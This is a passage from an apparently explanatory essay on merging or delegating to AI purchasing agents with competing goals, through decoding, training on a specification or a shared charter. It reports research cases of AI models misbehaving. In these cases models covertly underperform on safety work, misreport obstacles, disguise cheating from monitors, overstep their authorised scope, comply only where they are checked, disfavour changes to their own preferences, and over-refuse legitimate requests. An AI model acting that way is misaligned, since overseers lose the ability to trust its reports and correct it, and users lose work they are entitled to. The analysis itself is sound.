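The model tuned only for humour has a better average than either combination. This is consistent with the theory, because the target maximises reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference, and the humour model may have moved further away. Shi and colleagues could not measure that distance for their method. The 12.8 per cent gain is over another way of combining the models. On these numbers, the parties would have got a higher total by keeping only the humour model, though the helpfulness side would have lost. Weight averaging also came out ahead at three of the ten settings of the shares, mostly those that favoured helpfulness.

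The method only requires models to split text into the same tokens, so it can combine networks of different sizes. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other for general quality. With shares of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on coding, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone, and also did better on two reasoning tests. With nearly equal shares, its coding score fell to 22.0, lower than any of the three models scored alone. The shares are meant to divide influence between goals, but abilities evidently don't combine in the same proportions.

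Negative shares reverse a goal. Giving the harmlessness model a negative share made the combination steadily more harmful. A party that hands over a tuned model for merging therefore lets the recipient build an agent with the opposite goal, if the recipient also has the reference model.

While the combined agent runs, every parent must be in memory and process every fragment, so two full-sized agents take about twice the computation of one. Shi and colleagues reduced the memory needed by storing each tuned model as a small set of changes to a common network, which works only if the parents were tuned that way.

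### Fragments and whole replies

A second drawback is lower accuracy. The target is a policy over whole replies, but multi-objective decoding combines the models one fragment at a time, which Shi and colleagues acknowledged may make the results worse. Suppose that agents A and B each start half their replies with "Order" and half with "Ask". After "Order", A names the cheap supplier 99 per cent of the time and B names the clean one 99 per cent of the time. After "Ask", both always continue "for a new quote". Over whole replies, the geometric mean gives 83 per cent to asking for a quote, the only reply both agents are likely to give. An agent merged fragment by fragment still starts with "Order" half the time, because the first-word probabilities don't reflect the disagreement that follows. The correct probability for a first word depends on how much the agents agree over everything that could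 follow it, and as Tamine and colleagues point out, computing that means summing over all possible continuations.

Chan and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-2, an early language model, by combining the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Combining them fragment by fragment gave too much probability to bland endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then scored the same completions under a prompt asking for someone who was both. These scores correlated at 0.958 with the scores from combining whole replies and at 0.090 with those from combining fragments.

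Their remedy is to write many partial replies in parallel, weight each one to correct for the mismatch, and repeatedly copy the promising ones and drop the rest. With enough partial replies, this converges on the true target. It also works on bytes, so the models can divide text differently. However, it multiplies the computation, and it is harder to apply to an agent with tools, because the supplier's answers come between the agent's messages and neither model controls them.

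### Later methods

Other work from 2025 and 2026 tries to reduce computation by freezing one base network and steering it with smaller models that score each fragment as the network writes. An earlier version of this approach trained a separate scoring model for each goal. Since none of the scorers took account of the others during training, their scores could conflict, and the output then failed to match the requested shares. *PARM* (2025) replaces them with a single scorer that takes the shares as an input. *UniARM* (2026) goes further by using one set of parameters for all the goals, and reports better results with no extra computation at run time, including when a small scorer steers a larger model. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines merged weights with this kind of steering.

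These scorers resemble the separable scoring part that Dai hoped AIs could isolate in their own networks, but developers train them on examples of preferred replies instead of extracting them from an existing agent. To merge this way, each party would need to supply good examples of its goal, and the merged agent would get its general abilities from the frozen base network.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) changes the target by adjusting the shares as the reply grows, to help whichever goal is doing worst. In one comparison, the average reward for every goal was higher than with fixed equal shares. This method may suit a company serving many users, but two parties who had bargained for particular shares would have to bargain again over whether to give them up. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) still lets the user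 set how much each goal counts, and uses one scoring model per goal. "Common agency" is an economics term for cases in which several parties try to influence one agent.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation works only if both parents start from the same reference policy, because otherwise the two powers of π_ref don't recombine. If agents A and B come from different developers, multiplying their policies implicitly uses a blend of the two references as the starting point, including any habits unrelated to price or emissions. The parties can instead choose one reference and apply to it whatever changes each agent made to its own reference. They then have to agree on the shared reference, which determines what the merged agent does where neither goal applies.

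The rewards must also be on comparable scales. If A's side triples its rewards before training, equal shares give the cheapest and middle bids 47 per cent each, and the greenest falls from 27 per cent to 6. Training with a smaller β has the same effect. This is the incentive to misreport goals that Ngo worried about, and here a party can act on it without making a false statement.

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Swiss-Knife* that reward models have no natural scale. They normalise the scores within each batch of candidate replies, so that rescaling one model no longer changes what the shares mean. But normalising can remove information that the merger needs. In the orders for bolts and steel, clean bolts save 1 kg and clean steel saves 40 kg, each for €10 more. If the normaliser gives both agents' scores the same spread within every pair of offers, the two goals balance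 exactly in both orders, and the merged agent no longer has a reason to buy cheap bolts and clean steel. Fixing the scale once over a large, representative set of cases avoids this, as Tamine and colleagues did when they compared reward models. Parties to a merger would have to agree on the cases.

The combined policy also keeps the shares fixed, which serves both parties best only if they have similar beliefs about the world. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30, whatever its colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement in advance to an even split, which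 is worth 20 to each.

A robot that maximises a fixed average of their utilities can't carry out this plan. Once it sees the cake, the colour doesn't affect anyone's utility, so a robot that weights the utilities equally divides the cake evenly whatever its colour. Averaging the parents' probabilities, as Dai suggests for the new agent, doesn't help either, because the robot sees the colour before it acts.

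*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives the rule that an arrangement must follow if no other arrangement would be better for one party without being worse for the other. The agent judges each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the agent has since observed. When the cake turns out red, equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20.

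Over a long period the shift can be drastic. Suppose that B's side gave a 60 per cent probability to each of ten monthly events, such as rises in the price of carbon permits, that A's side gave each 40 per cent, and that all ten happened. If the two sides began with equal shares, B's share would now be about 58 times A's. Both sides would have accepted this arrangement at the start, since each expected to be the better forecaster. The result assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Two models trained on largely the same text may disagree less than Alice and Bob.

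The rule is hard to apply to language models because the implied reward mixes beliefs with goals. Agent A may favour a bid because it values the low price or because it thinks late delivery is unlikely, and the ratio of π_A to π_ref is the same in both cases, so the parties would need to record their forecasts separately. If both models ran side by side, the parties could then change the exponent *s* after each observation. A single network trained on a fixed sum of rewards has no such exponent, so the side that had forecast better would have to ask for it to be retrained.

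## Training one network on an agreed specification

Running two tuned models side by side lets the parties adjust the shares later, but they have to keep both networks for as long as the merged agent runs. They could instead train a single network to behave as agreed. They would write down what it should do, turn the text into training material, pick a network to start from, train it, and test it on cases left out of training. Both old agents could then hand over their resources and shut down, as in Dai's construction. AI developers already do most of this, except that only one party writes the text. Examples of such texts are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's model spec.

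### What the specification has to settle

A specification for the purchasing agent could be short:

1. Buy what the order asks for, by its deadline and within its budget. Ask a person before signing any contract that runs for more than a year.
2. Among the offers that remain, count every kilogram of emissions as €1 and take the offer with the lowest total.
3. If an emissions figure is uncertain, use the best estimate. Count an offset certificate only if an independent auditor has confirmed it.
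4. If these rules leave a case open and more than €5,000 depends on it, ask both departments.

Rule 1 takes priority, so no saving in money or emissions justifies breaking it. Rule 2 states both goals and the exchange rate between them. With the earlier figures, it again leads to clean steel and cheap bolts. Rules 3 and 4 cover cases that nobody can list in advance.

The exchange rate expresses the same weighting as the shares. If A loses one point per euro, B loses one point per kilogram, and A's share is *s*, then a kilogram is worth (1 − s)/s euros to the merged agent. Equal shares give €1, and a two-thirds share for A gives €0.50. The parties can also bargain over the rate directly without comparing points, though either side can still exaggerate how much it cares. Under a flat rate, the hundredth tonne counts as much as the first, so parties who object to that would have to write a schedule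 of rates.

Specifications often contain contradictions, gaps and vague trade-offs, according to *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper mainly about the difference between the preferences that models state and those that their choices reveal. These give the annotators and algorithms that rank replies during training a lot of discretion, which can undo part of the bargain in a merger. For example, Rule 2 doesn't mention the lorry that delivers the steel, so if A's side prepares the examples, the lorry's emissions may never appear in them.

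*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses disagreement among models to find problems in their specifications. The study generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, and collected answers from twelve leading models. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specifications were 5 to 13 times as common. The scenarios revealed contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and passages too coarse to distinguish a good reply from a better one.

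The two departments could run the same test on their draft before they train anything. They would give several models the draft and a few thousand invented orders, then read the cases where the models chose differently. If half the models counted the lorry, rule 2 needs another sentence. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the text is clear, because models trained on similar material may share a misreading.

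### From text to training material

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studies models that are rewarded for misbehaving after they have been given a character. The researchers train that character from a written constitution in three stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 writes documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them. A language model learns facts by predicting text, and it can learn a description of its own conduct the same way.

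The second stage is context distillation. A stronger model writes questions to which one of the rules applies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answers them with the constitution in its prompt and an instruction to consider it while reasoning. The researchers keep the cases in which both the reasoning and the answer fit the constitution, then train on them with the constitution removed from the prompt, so the model has to learn to behave this way without the text. The training data also includes mathematics and programming problems, presumably so that the model doesn't lose those skills.

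In the third stage, the model writes its own replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks each one against the constitution, and Sonnet's verdict becomes the reward. This stage lasts only 60 training steps and again mixes in ordinary problems.

Even a small change can involve a large amount of training material. *AuditBench* (2026) built models with particular hidden behaviours to test methods for finding them. For each behaviour, one model wrote a story about researchers who discover it in a fictional AI, with about ten key facts, and a smaller model expanded the story into 40,000 documents. Claude's 2026 constitution has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) gave a model the whole constitution when it drafted training stories, but only the relevant section when it wrote a reply to a question.

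*Constitutional adapters* also includes a control. The researchers had a model write a handbook for a fictional trade, similar to the constitution in structure and tone, that gave advice on careful work and didn't mention ethics or AI. They then trained on it with almost the same pipeline. If training on either text produces the same change, the constitution's values can't be the cause. The manufacturer could do the same with a handbook on filing invoices. B's side would then learn whether a change in buying came from the exchange rate or from fine-tuning on thousands of documents about purchasing.

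Ordinary software can grade rule 2 by reading the invoice and adding price and emissions. Rules 3 and 4 need a language model as judge, and that judge will have its own leanings. Claude models wrote the training documents in all three of these projects, and in *It's Just a Small Weapon* a Claude model also graded the replies. If one party's developer supplies the model that writes the examples or grades the replies, the other party should read a good sample of the examples and graded replies.

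### Which network to start from

Starting from agent A's network keeps everything A has learned about suppliers, tools and tax rules, which makes sense if A is the more capable buyer. But A's goal is already in the weights and B's has to be trained in, so the result leans towards A's goal if training stops early. B's side also has to trust whatever A's developer did to the weights before the negotiation. Starting from B's network reverses both problems. A party that accepts the other's network could ask for something in return, such as control over the choice of graders.

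The new network could start from the base model, which contains neither agent's goal. If A and B both came from that model, it is also the reference policy from which the formula for the combined policy starts. However, training would have to rebuild the skills that each agent gained from fine-tuning, and this option isn't available if the agents came from different base models.

Training a new network from both agents suits agents from rival developers, because neither party starts with an advantage and both can watch the construction from the beginning, as in Dai's method. A and B could each write example replies, or the new network could learn to imitate the geometric mean of their two policies. This method costs the most, and the new network will also pick up habits that nobody negotiated, such as one agent's preference for the first line of a price list.

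### Training on a weighted sum of rewards

If one grader scores cost and another scores emissions, the simplest way to train on both is to reward the same sum that defines the combined policy, s · R_A + (1 − s) · R_B. The network writes several replies to a prompt, each reply receives this combined score, and training makes the better ones more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, compares each reply's score with the scores of the others for the same prompt. Adding 100 points to every cost score therefore has no effect, but multiplying every cost score by ten gives cost ten times as much weight in the sum.

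Suppose that cost scores spread over 10 points and emission scores over 1, and that the sides have agreed on equal shares.

| Offer | Cost score | Emission score | Combined score | Combined score with cost divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.9 | 2.95 | 0.70 |
| Clean | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Cost has ten times as much influence on the result as emissions. The cheap offer wins easily, although the middle offer achieves nine tenths of the emission saving for half the extra cost. The clean offer would beat the cheap one only if B's side had a share of more than ten elevenths. This can happen even when both sides act in good faith. A program may score cost in euros, which vary widely, while a language model scores emissions from 1 to 10 and gives nearly every offer a 7.

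Normalising the scores within each order works poorly, as the example of the bolts and steel showed. Scoring both goals in the same unit is better. With the exchange rate from rule 2, the reward is minus the sum of the price and €1 per kilogram.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a study of AI agents that train other models, combines test scores by a different method, which suits goals without a common unit. For each test, it measures the fraction of the gap between the starting model's score and a perfect score that the trained model closes, then takes the geometric mean of these fractions. A network that closes 90 per cent of the gap on one test and none on another scores 0, while one that closes 40 per cent on both scores 40 per cent. An ordinary average would rank the first network higher, at 45 per cent.

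The geometric mean also doesn't depend on the scale of either side's scores, because multiplying one side's scores by ten leaves its fraction unchanged. For two goals, it ranks networks by the product of the two gains, the rule the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950. If the parties have unequal shares, those shares can be used as exponents. But Chen and colleagues use the measure to choose between finished networks, so training still needs another way to reward individual replies. The parties would also have to agree on each side's starting score, since a side benefits from having its own set low.

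### Evidence that specifications take hold

The experiment closest to a merger comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who trained a model to adopt the preferences of a group. They drew citizens' profiles, including age, occupation and income, from United States census data and randomly assigned each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans. A large language model played the citizens, six of whom voted on each question about which of two outcomes is better. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to choose each outcome as often as the citizens had voted for it. To protect the model's other abilities, they also penalised changes in its internal activity on general text.

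Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on the test questions from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The 2,550 test questions were new, but they used the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, in which each outcome had appeared about 55 times on average. The test therefore shows that the model learned the assembly's ranking of a fixed list. Mazeika and colleagues also report that the model's answers on policy proposals moved away from the cluster formed by most language models, which they take as evidence of generalisation. That evidence is weaker if many of the proposals were also among the 373 outcomes.

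Voting is also a poor way to combine goals of unequal urgency. Suppose three members of an assembly care only about price and three only about emissions. They split three to three over both the bolts and the steel, so each target is 50 per cent, and the network learns nothing about when paying €10 more is worthwhile. Members who each weigh money against emissions would do better, but they would have solved the merger's main problem before voting. Utilities also express firm prohibitions badly, as Mazeika and colleagues mention, and Rule 1 would need an infinite value somewhere.

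Laboratories have trained models directly on written rules. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) summarises work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained models to read and reason about a set of safety principles before acting. They found about 30 times fewer covert actions in some models. That is a large effect on a rule that, like rule 1, forbids something, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model can learn to pay €10 for 40 kg and refuse to pay it for 1 kg.

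OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and taking only the actions its user had permitted. The company credited changes ranging from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of replies in reinforcement learning. A merger that starts from a finished network can't change the data that network was pretrained on.

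### Whether agents could run the training

To merge without people doing the work, agents A and B need to design and run the training themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes away safety failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues went much further in work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

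The experiment covered ten failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and power-seeking. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote the code. A separate monitor then read the code and blocked methods that used test questions or copied behaviour from a stronger model. If the method was allowed, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received its score on three to five tests. It could read the other agents' results before its next attempt.

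For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held in longer conversations with an AI auditor and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. On deception they closed 85 per cent on average across runs, while methods from six experienced researchers averaged 20 per cent. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts.

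Two further experiments resemble a merger more closely because the agents had to satisfy several goals at once. In the first, teams of twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models and improved them on all ten failures together. In the second, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could only write training data, and the researchers rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset had about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

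This is encouraging for parties that want to start from a base model or another early version, since a few thousand well-chosen examples had a large effect. However, the 65 per cent is the best result of more than 50 tries, scored on the same audit that the agent had been optimising. Each of the ten failures also has a best score at one end of the scale, because less deception is always better, whereas an exchange rate can be too high or too low. An agent that pays €5 to save a kilogram breaks rule 2 just as one that pays nothing does, so agents optimising a score would need a test that penalises both errors.

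Monitors also found attempts to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 trajectories. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the attempts became a reported method. But A and B might have more reason to cheat, because they would have a stake in how the trained model turned out and these agents did not.

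The parties would worry more about a failure that is harder to notice. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions on safety research, or reported obstacles that didn't exist. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes their follow-up test, in which Astra completed about 10 per cent of hidden checklist items when a task was framed as safety research and about 16 per cent when a matching task was framed as capabilities research. In most of the original sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. One of the researchers said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Still, if agent A put less care into the emissions examples, the evidence would look similar, and B's side would need to compare A's work on both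 halves of the task to notice.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Even a developer that writes all the rules itself can struggle to satisfy two of them at once. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

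The model was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing one, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which reports that Jain called it difficult to balance staying within permitted limits against pushing through obstacles. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the original Wall Street Journal report did not name them.

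The reports are consistent with the idea that the drive to finish tasks may have outweighed the limits on scope, but OpenAI has yet to investigate the cause, and no outsider has seen the scores. The case is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose agents worked on small models or an early version, against a list of failures that people already knew how to measure. OpenAI was training its most capable system for long tasks, where an agent has many more chances to overstep. The manufacturer's rule 1 contains the same tension, since the agent must fill the order by the deadline and also stop and ask before signing a long contract.

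### How the training fails, and how each failure shows

**Surface compliance.** A network may learn to comply only where its graders check. The purchasing agent would then discuss emissions in every report but buy high-emission steel whenever nobody compares the report with the invoice. After its models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted targets. The departments could similarly give the agent an order that no offer can fill under the rules. An agent that follows the rules would report that it cannot fill the order, while one that has learned only to appear compliant would buy something and describe it as allowed.

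The agent's own account of its work is weak evidence either way. According to OpenAI's test report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

Crowding out happens when one score rises while another falls, so a single combined score can hide the loss. In the main experiments of Chen and colleagues, the ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Their 200-question check on general abilities missed these losses because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a 3-point loss would take roughly sixteen times as many.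 Each department therefore needs a separate score for its own goal, and enough test orders to detect the smallest loss it would refuse to accept.

**Narrow training.** Chen and colleagues found that gains from optimising a single test did not carry over to others, so they used several from different sources. Similarly, a high score on new pairs of steel offers is weak evidence that the purchasing agent will handle a ten-year contract with a discount well. The held-out cases have to differ in kind from the training cases. They should also include orders where the right answer is to ignore emissions, because otherwise an agent that always buys clean would get full marks. The *AuditBench* team tested a trained behaviour in scenarios that called for it, but they only wanted to know how strongly it appeared.

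**Earlier values that survive.** Fine-tuning adjusts an existing network without first removing its old goal. After its training, Llama still departed from the citizens' majority on 9.4 per cent of questions. Some of that must be noise, since six votes give only a rough target. If an earlier preference also survived, the errors would lean towards the model's original choices instead of scattering. Parties that start from agent A should therefore check whether the merged agent's mistakes are mostly cheap purchases.

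Some methods can make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues cite work which found that training a model to answer consistently can strengthen misaligned tendencies it already has. A model may also disfavor changes to its own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models more strongly disfavor outcomes in which their preferences later reverse, though they add that this does not show that current models actively resist retraining. The finding is still relevant here because a merger that uses one parent as the starting network changes that parent's preferences.

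A retrained network might also keep its old goal under only some prompts. Gilg and colleagues found that a persona in the prompt could nearly reverse a model's preferences, so A's former standing instructions might bring back much of A's old goal. The parties can easily test for this by running the merged agent under each parent's old prompt and checking whether the exchange rate changes.

**Erosion by later training.** According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra improved at staying within its authorised scope, and its intended successor then did worse. This sequence is consistent with erosion, but the reports don't establish that further training overwrote the earlier gain. The automated-researcher study and Anthropic's summary both state that nobody tested whether the improvements they describe survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The purchasing agent will get that kind of training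 when the manufacturer wants it to learn new software.

The parties can detect erosion by running a fixed set of test orders after every update and checking whether the exchange rate slowly changes from one version to the next. One possible remedy comes from a literature survey compiled by the agents in Chen and colleagues' study. Its entry on forgetting describes two works from 2025 and 2026 in which a network that stays close to the original model acts as a teacher during later training, which limits how much the new training erases. The departments could freeze a copy of the merged agent on the day they both approve it and use that copy as the teacher in each update. This would hold the exchange rate in place, but it would also pull the new version back towards the old tax rules unless somebody chose which cases the copy should teach.

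## Handing decisions to a shared agent under a jointly written prompt

The two departments could write their compromise into a prompt instead of training a network. Agents A and B would agree on a charter and put it in the system prompt of a copy of an existing model. They would give this shared agent a purchasing account, access to the suppliers' websites and authority to sign orders. A and B would then send it requests instead of buying things themselves.

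The four rules of the purchasing specification could serve as the charter unchanged. Both sides can read all of it, and it costs almost nothing compared with a training run. If a rule turns out badly, the parties can replace it the same day. Neither side has to hand over a tuned model, which the other could use against it by giving that model a negative share.

The main weakness is that the developer's training, which neither A nor B chose, determines how the model interprets a vague rule and how strictly it follows a clear one.

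The parties could instead train a new network on their specification and use it as an arbiter, an agent that settles the questions they refer to it, or they could merge. From outside, either arrangement looks much the same as a shared agent working under a joint prompt.

| Arrangement | Where the compromise is | What happens to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared agent under a charter | In a text that an existing model reads | Both keep running, with their old goals and everything they have not handed over |
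| Newly trained arbiter | In the weights of the new network | Both keep running, with their old goals and everything they have not handed over |
| Merger | In weights, text or both | Both hand over everything and shut down |

As long as A keeps running, it still wants cheap steel. It might word its requests so that clean offers look risky, or argue for an interpretation of the charter that favors it. A and B would therefore have to keep watching each other. Merger appealed to Dai because a single check would be enough, and delegation loses that advantage.

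### What the parties have to settle first

The parties need a model to run the charter on. Either parent's network would keep its trained preference, and the charter would have to overcome that preference on every order. A model from an outside developer isn't designed to favour either side, but the developer can update or retire it without asking them. The parties can avoid this by choosing a model with downloadable weights and keeping their own copy.

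The parties also have to decide who may change the prompt. If either can edit it alone, neither of them is bound by it. They could keep it in a system that sends the agent a new version only after both have signed it with their own cryptographic keys. Ordinary software would check the signatures, so neither party could get a change through by telling the agent that the other had agreed.

*AI 2027*, a detailed forecast scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), includes a fictional example of such a procedure. A committee of company executives and government officials oversees the leading American AI, and the whole committee must approve any change to the AI's specification. The committee's formally approved orders outrank those of any single project leader. All members can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so that none of them can use it to plot against the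 others.

The instructions agents receive may also conflict. Inside one company, a manager can settle a conflict between two agents. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work for different owners, covers conflicts between independent principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf agents act. Nobody has the authority to settle these conflicts alone, so the protocol allows for mutual agreement, a policy fixed in advance, or an arbiter whom both principals accept. The purchasing charter uses the first two. Its exchange rate of €1 per kilogram is a policy fixed in advance, and rule 4 sends expensive open questions back to both departments for agreement.

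The same problem arises in law for trustees and company directors who owe duties to several people at once. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) mentions getting consent from all the principals as one solution. That would be unworkable for a system with millions of users, but two departments can do it.

The last question is whether each side can take back its budget. Suppose either department may withdraw at any time, and the bolts are bought before the steel. The shared agent buys cheap bolts, as A would have done anyway. A then withdraws and buys cheap steel. B has given up 1 kg on the bolts and never gets the 40 kg it expected on the steel. A notice period covering several orders would reduce this risk, as would a deposit that the leaver forfeits. But such measures make it harder for a side to leave if the agent interprets the charter badly.

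### A bid the charter does not cover

Suppose a new supplier offers steel for €100, with emissions of 45 kg. It also offers to collect and remelt scrap metal from the manufacturer's workshop, which it estimates will save 38 kg of emissions elsewhere. The clean steel costs €110 and emits 10 kg, so its total under rule 2 is 120. The new offer's total is 145 if the agent ignores the scrap and 107 if it counts the estimated saving.

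Rule 3 supports two readings. It requires the agent to use the best estimate when a figure is uncertain, and 38 kg is the only estimate available. But it also requires an independent audit before the agent counts an offset certificate, and the scrap collection resembles an offset, though it has no certificate. Rule 4 doesn't help because far less than €5,000 depends on one order. The agent has to choose a reading, and the charter gives it no reason to prefer either.

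Under the same charter, one model might accept the supplier's figure and buy. Another might have learned in training to distrust green claims, and would buy the clean steel. A third might stop to write to both departments, although rule 4 does not call for it, and miss the deadline in rule 1.

Rule 4 also does not account for how the stakes add up across orders. Over 1,000 such orders, the first model saves €10,000 compared with clean steel, but it emits 35 tonnes more if the scrap savings aren't real. No single order comes near the limit for asking.

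A person who spots the pattern can fix it by adding a sentence to the prompt, for example that savings outside the supplier's own works count only after an audit. Fixing a trained network would take new examples and another round of tests. The parents, A and B, are also still running, which they would not be after a merger, so the shared agent can ask them how they would read a rule once someone has noticed the gap.

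### How much a prompt can change

A prompt can change a model's behavior a lot, as the persona experiment showed. Getting a model to stay within set limits while it deals with other people seems to be harder. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 leading models as representatives of one party against another.

In a typical case, the agent sells a car for an owner who asks $15,000 but would accept $12,000 and wants that minimum kept secret. The buyer flatters the agent, invents deadlines and asks for the lowest price. The agent fails if it reveals the secret or gives way under pressure. It also fails if it refuses a legitimate request, such as the owner asking it to summarise her own notes.

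Nine of the models failed in at most about 20 per cent of cases, and three failed in more than half. Those three leaked information in only about 3 per cent of conversations but refused a legitimate request in 67 per cent. They already failed this way without any special instructions. Li and Shi then wrote a prompt of seven ranked rules, based on more than 50 failed conversations. With this prompt, the nine models still failed in less than 20 per cent of cases, but the other three did not improve to that level. One of them, GPT-5, failed in 93 per cent of new cases.

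Knowing a model's developer didn't help predict its behavior either. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was in the better group and its later Qwen3.5-27B in the worse one. Parties who upgrade their model may therefore get an agent that behaves quite differently under the same charter. Li and Shi also found that every method they tried, including training smaller models to imitate a well-prompted one, reduced leaks only by increasing refusals.

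A shared agent would face the same pressure from suppliers. It would also know things each parent would rather keep from the other, such as the lowest exchange rate B's side would have accepted.

### One agent, several principals

The closest test of a shared agent comes from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. They describe the agent's task in nearly the terms of Dai's merged agent. It should maximise a weighted sum of the users' utilities, while obeying firm rules about who outranks whom and who may see what. They tested 26 models on three kinds of office work:

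- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive orders a halt to a project, for example, while an engineer asks the agent to continue it and blog about it. The agent must choose which requests to accept, according to rank and the company's overall interest, and then carry them out within fixed limits such as a word count.
- **Restricted information.** The agent guards something like a salary database. Some users may see it, and others try to talk their way in, sometimes with false claims of authority.
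- **Scheduling.** The agent must find a meeting time by asking people for their availability, which they may reveal only in part.

The scores below run from 0 to 100. The first column penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly refused requests.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting data | Helping authorised users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.5 | 87.8 | 98.6 | 60.3 | 53.5 |
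| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 95.9 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |

In the first column, the scores of OpenAI's models fall from 94.5 to 57.1 and then rise to 96.9 over four releases. Some of this may come from the strict grading, which gave no credit for answers in the wrong format. Even so, a department that relied on GPT-5.1 to sort its requests and accepted the next version would have got much worse results. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, had the best overall result, so parties who want to keep their own copy of the model need not accept a weaker one.

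Conflict between users made the models worse at following instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out compatible requests correctly 94.2 per cent of the time and conflicting ones 86.8 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 per cent, while GLM-5.3 lost only three points. Long conversations also weakened the protection of data. Claude Sonnet 5 kept 99.7 per cent of its secrets in the first round and 91.1 per cent by the tenth, so a party that tests the shared agent with a single question will overestimate how well it protects data.

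Part of the trouble may come from how these models receive text. The interfaces in the study had one channel for "the user", so Yang and colleagues had to put everybody's messages into it, each labelled with a name. The model can tell who is speaking only from these labels. Training also usually reduces people's preferences to a single reward, which gives a model little practice in keeping two people's wishes apart. Yang and colleagues recommend that software outside the model, rather than the prompt, control who may do what.

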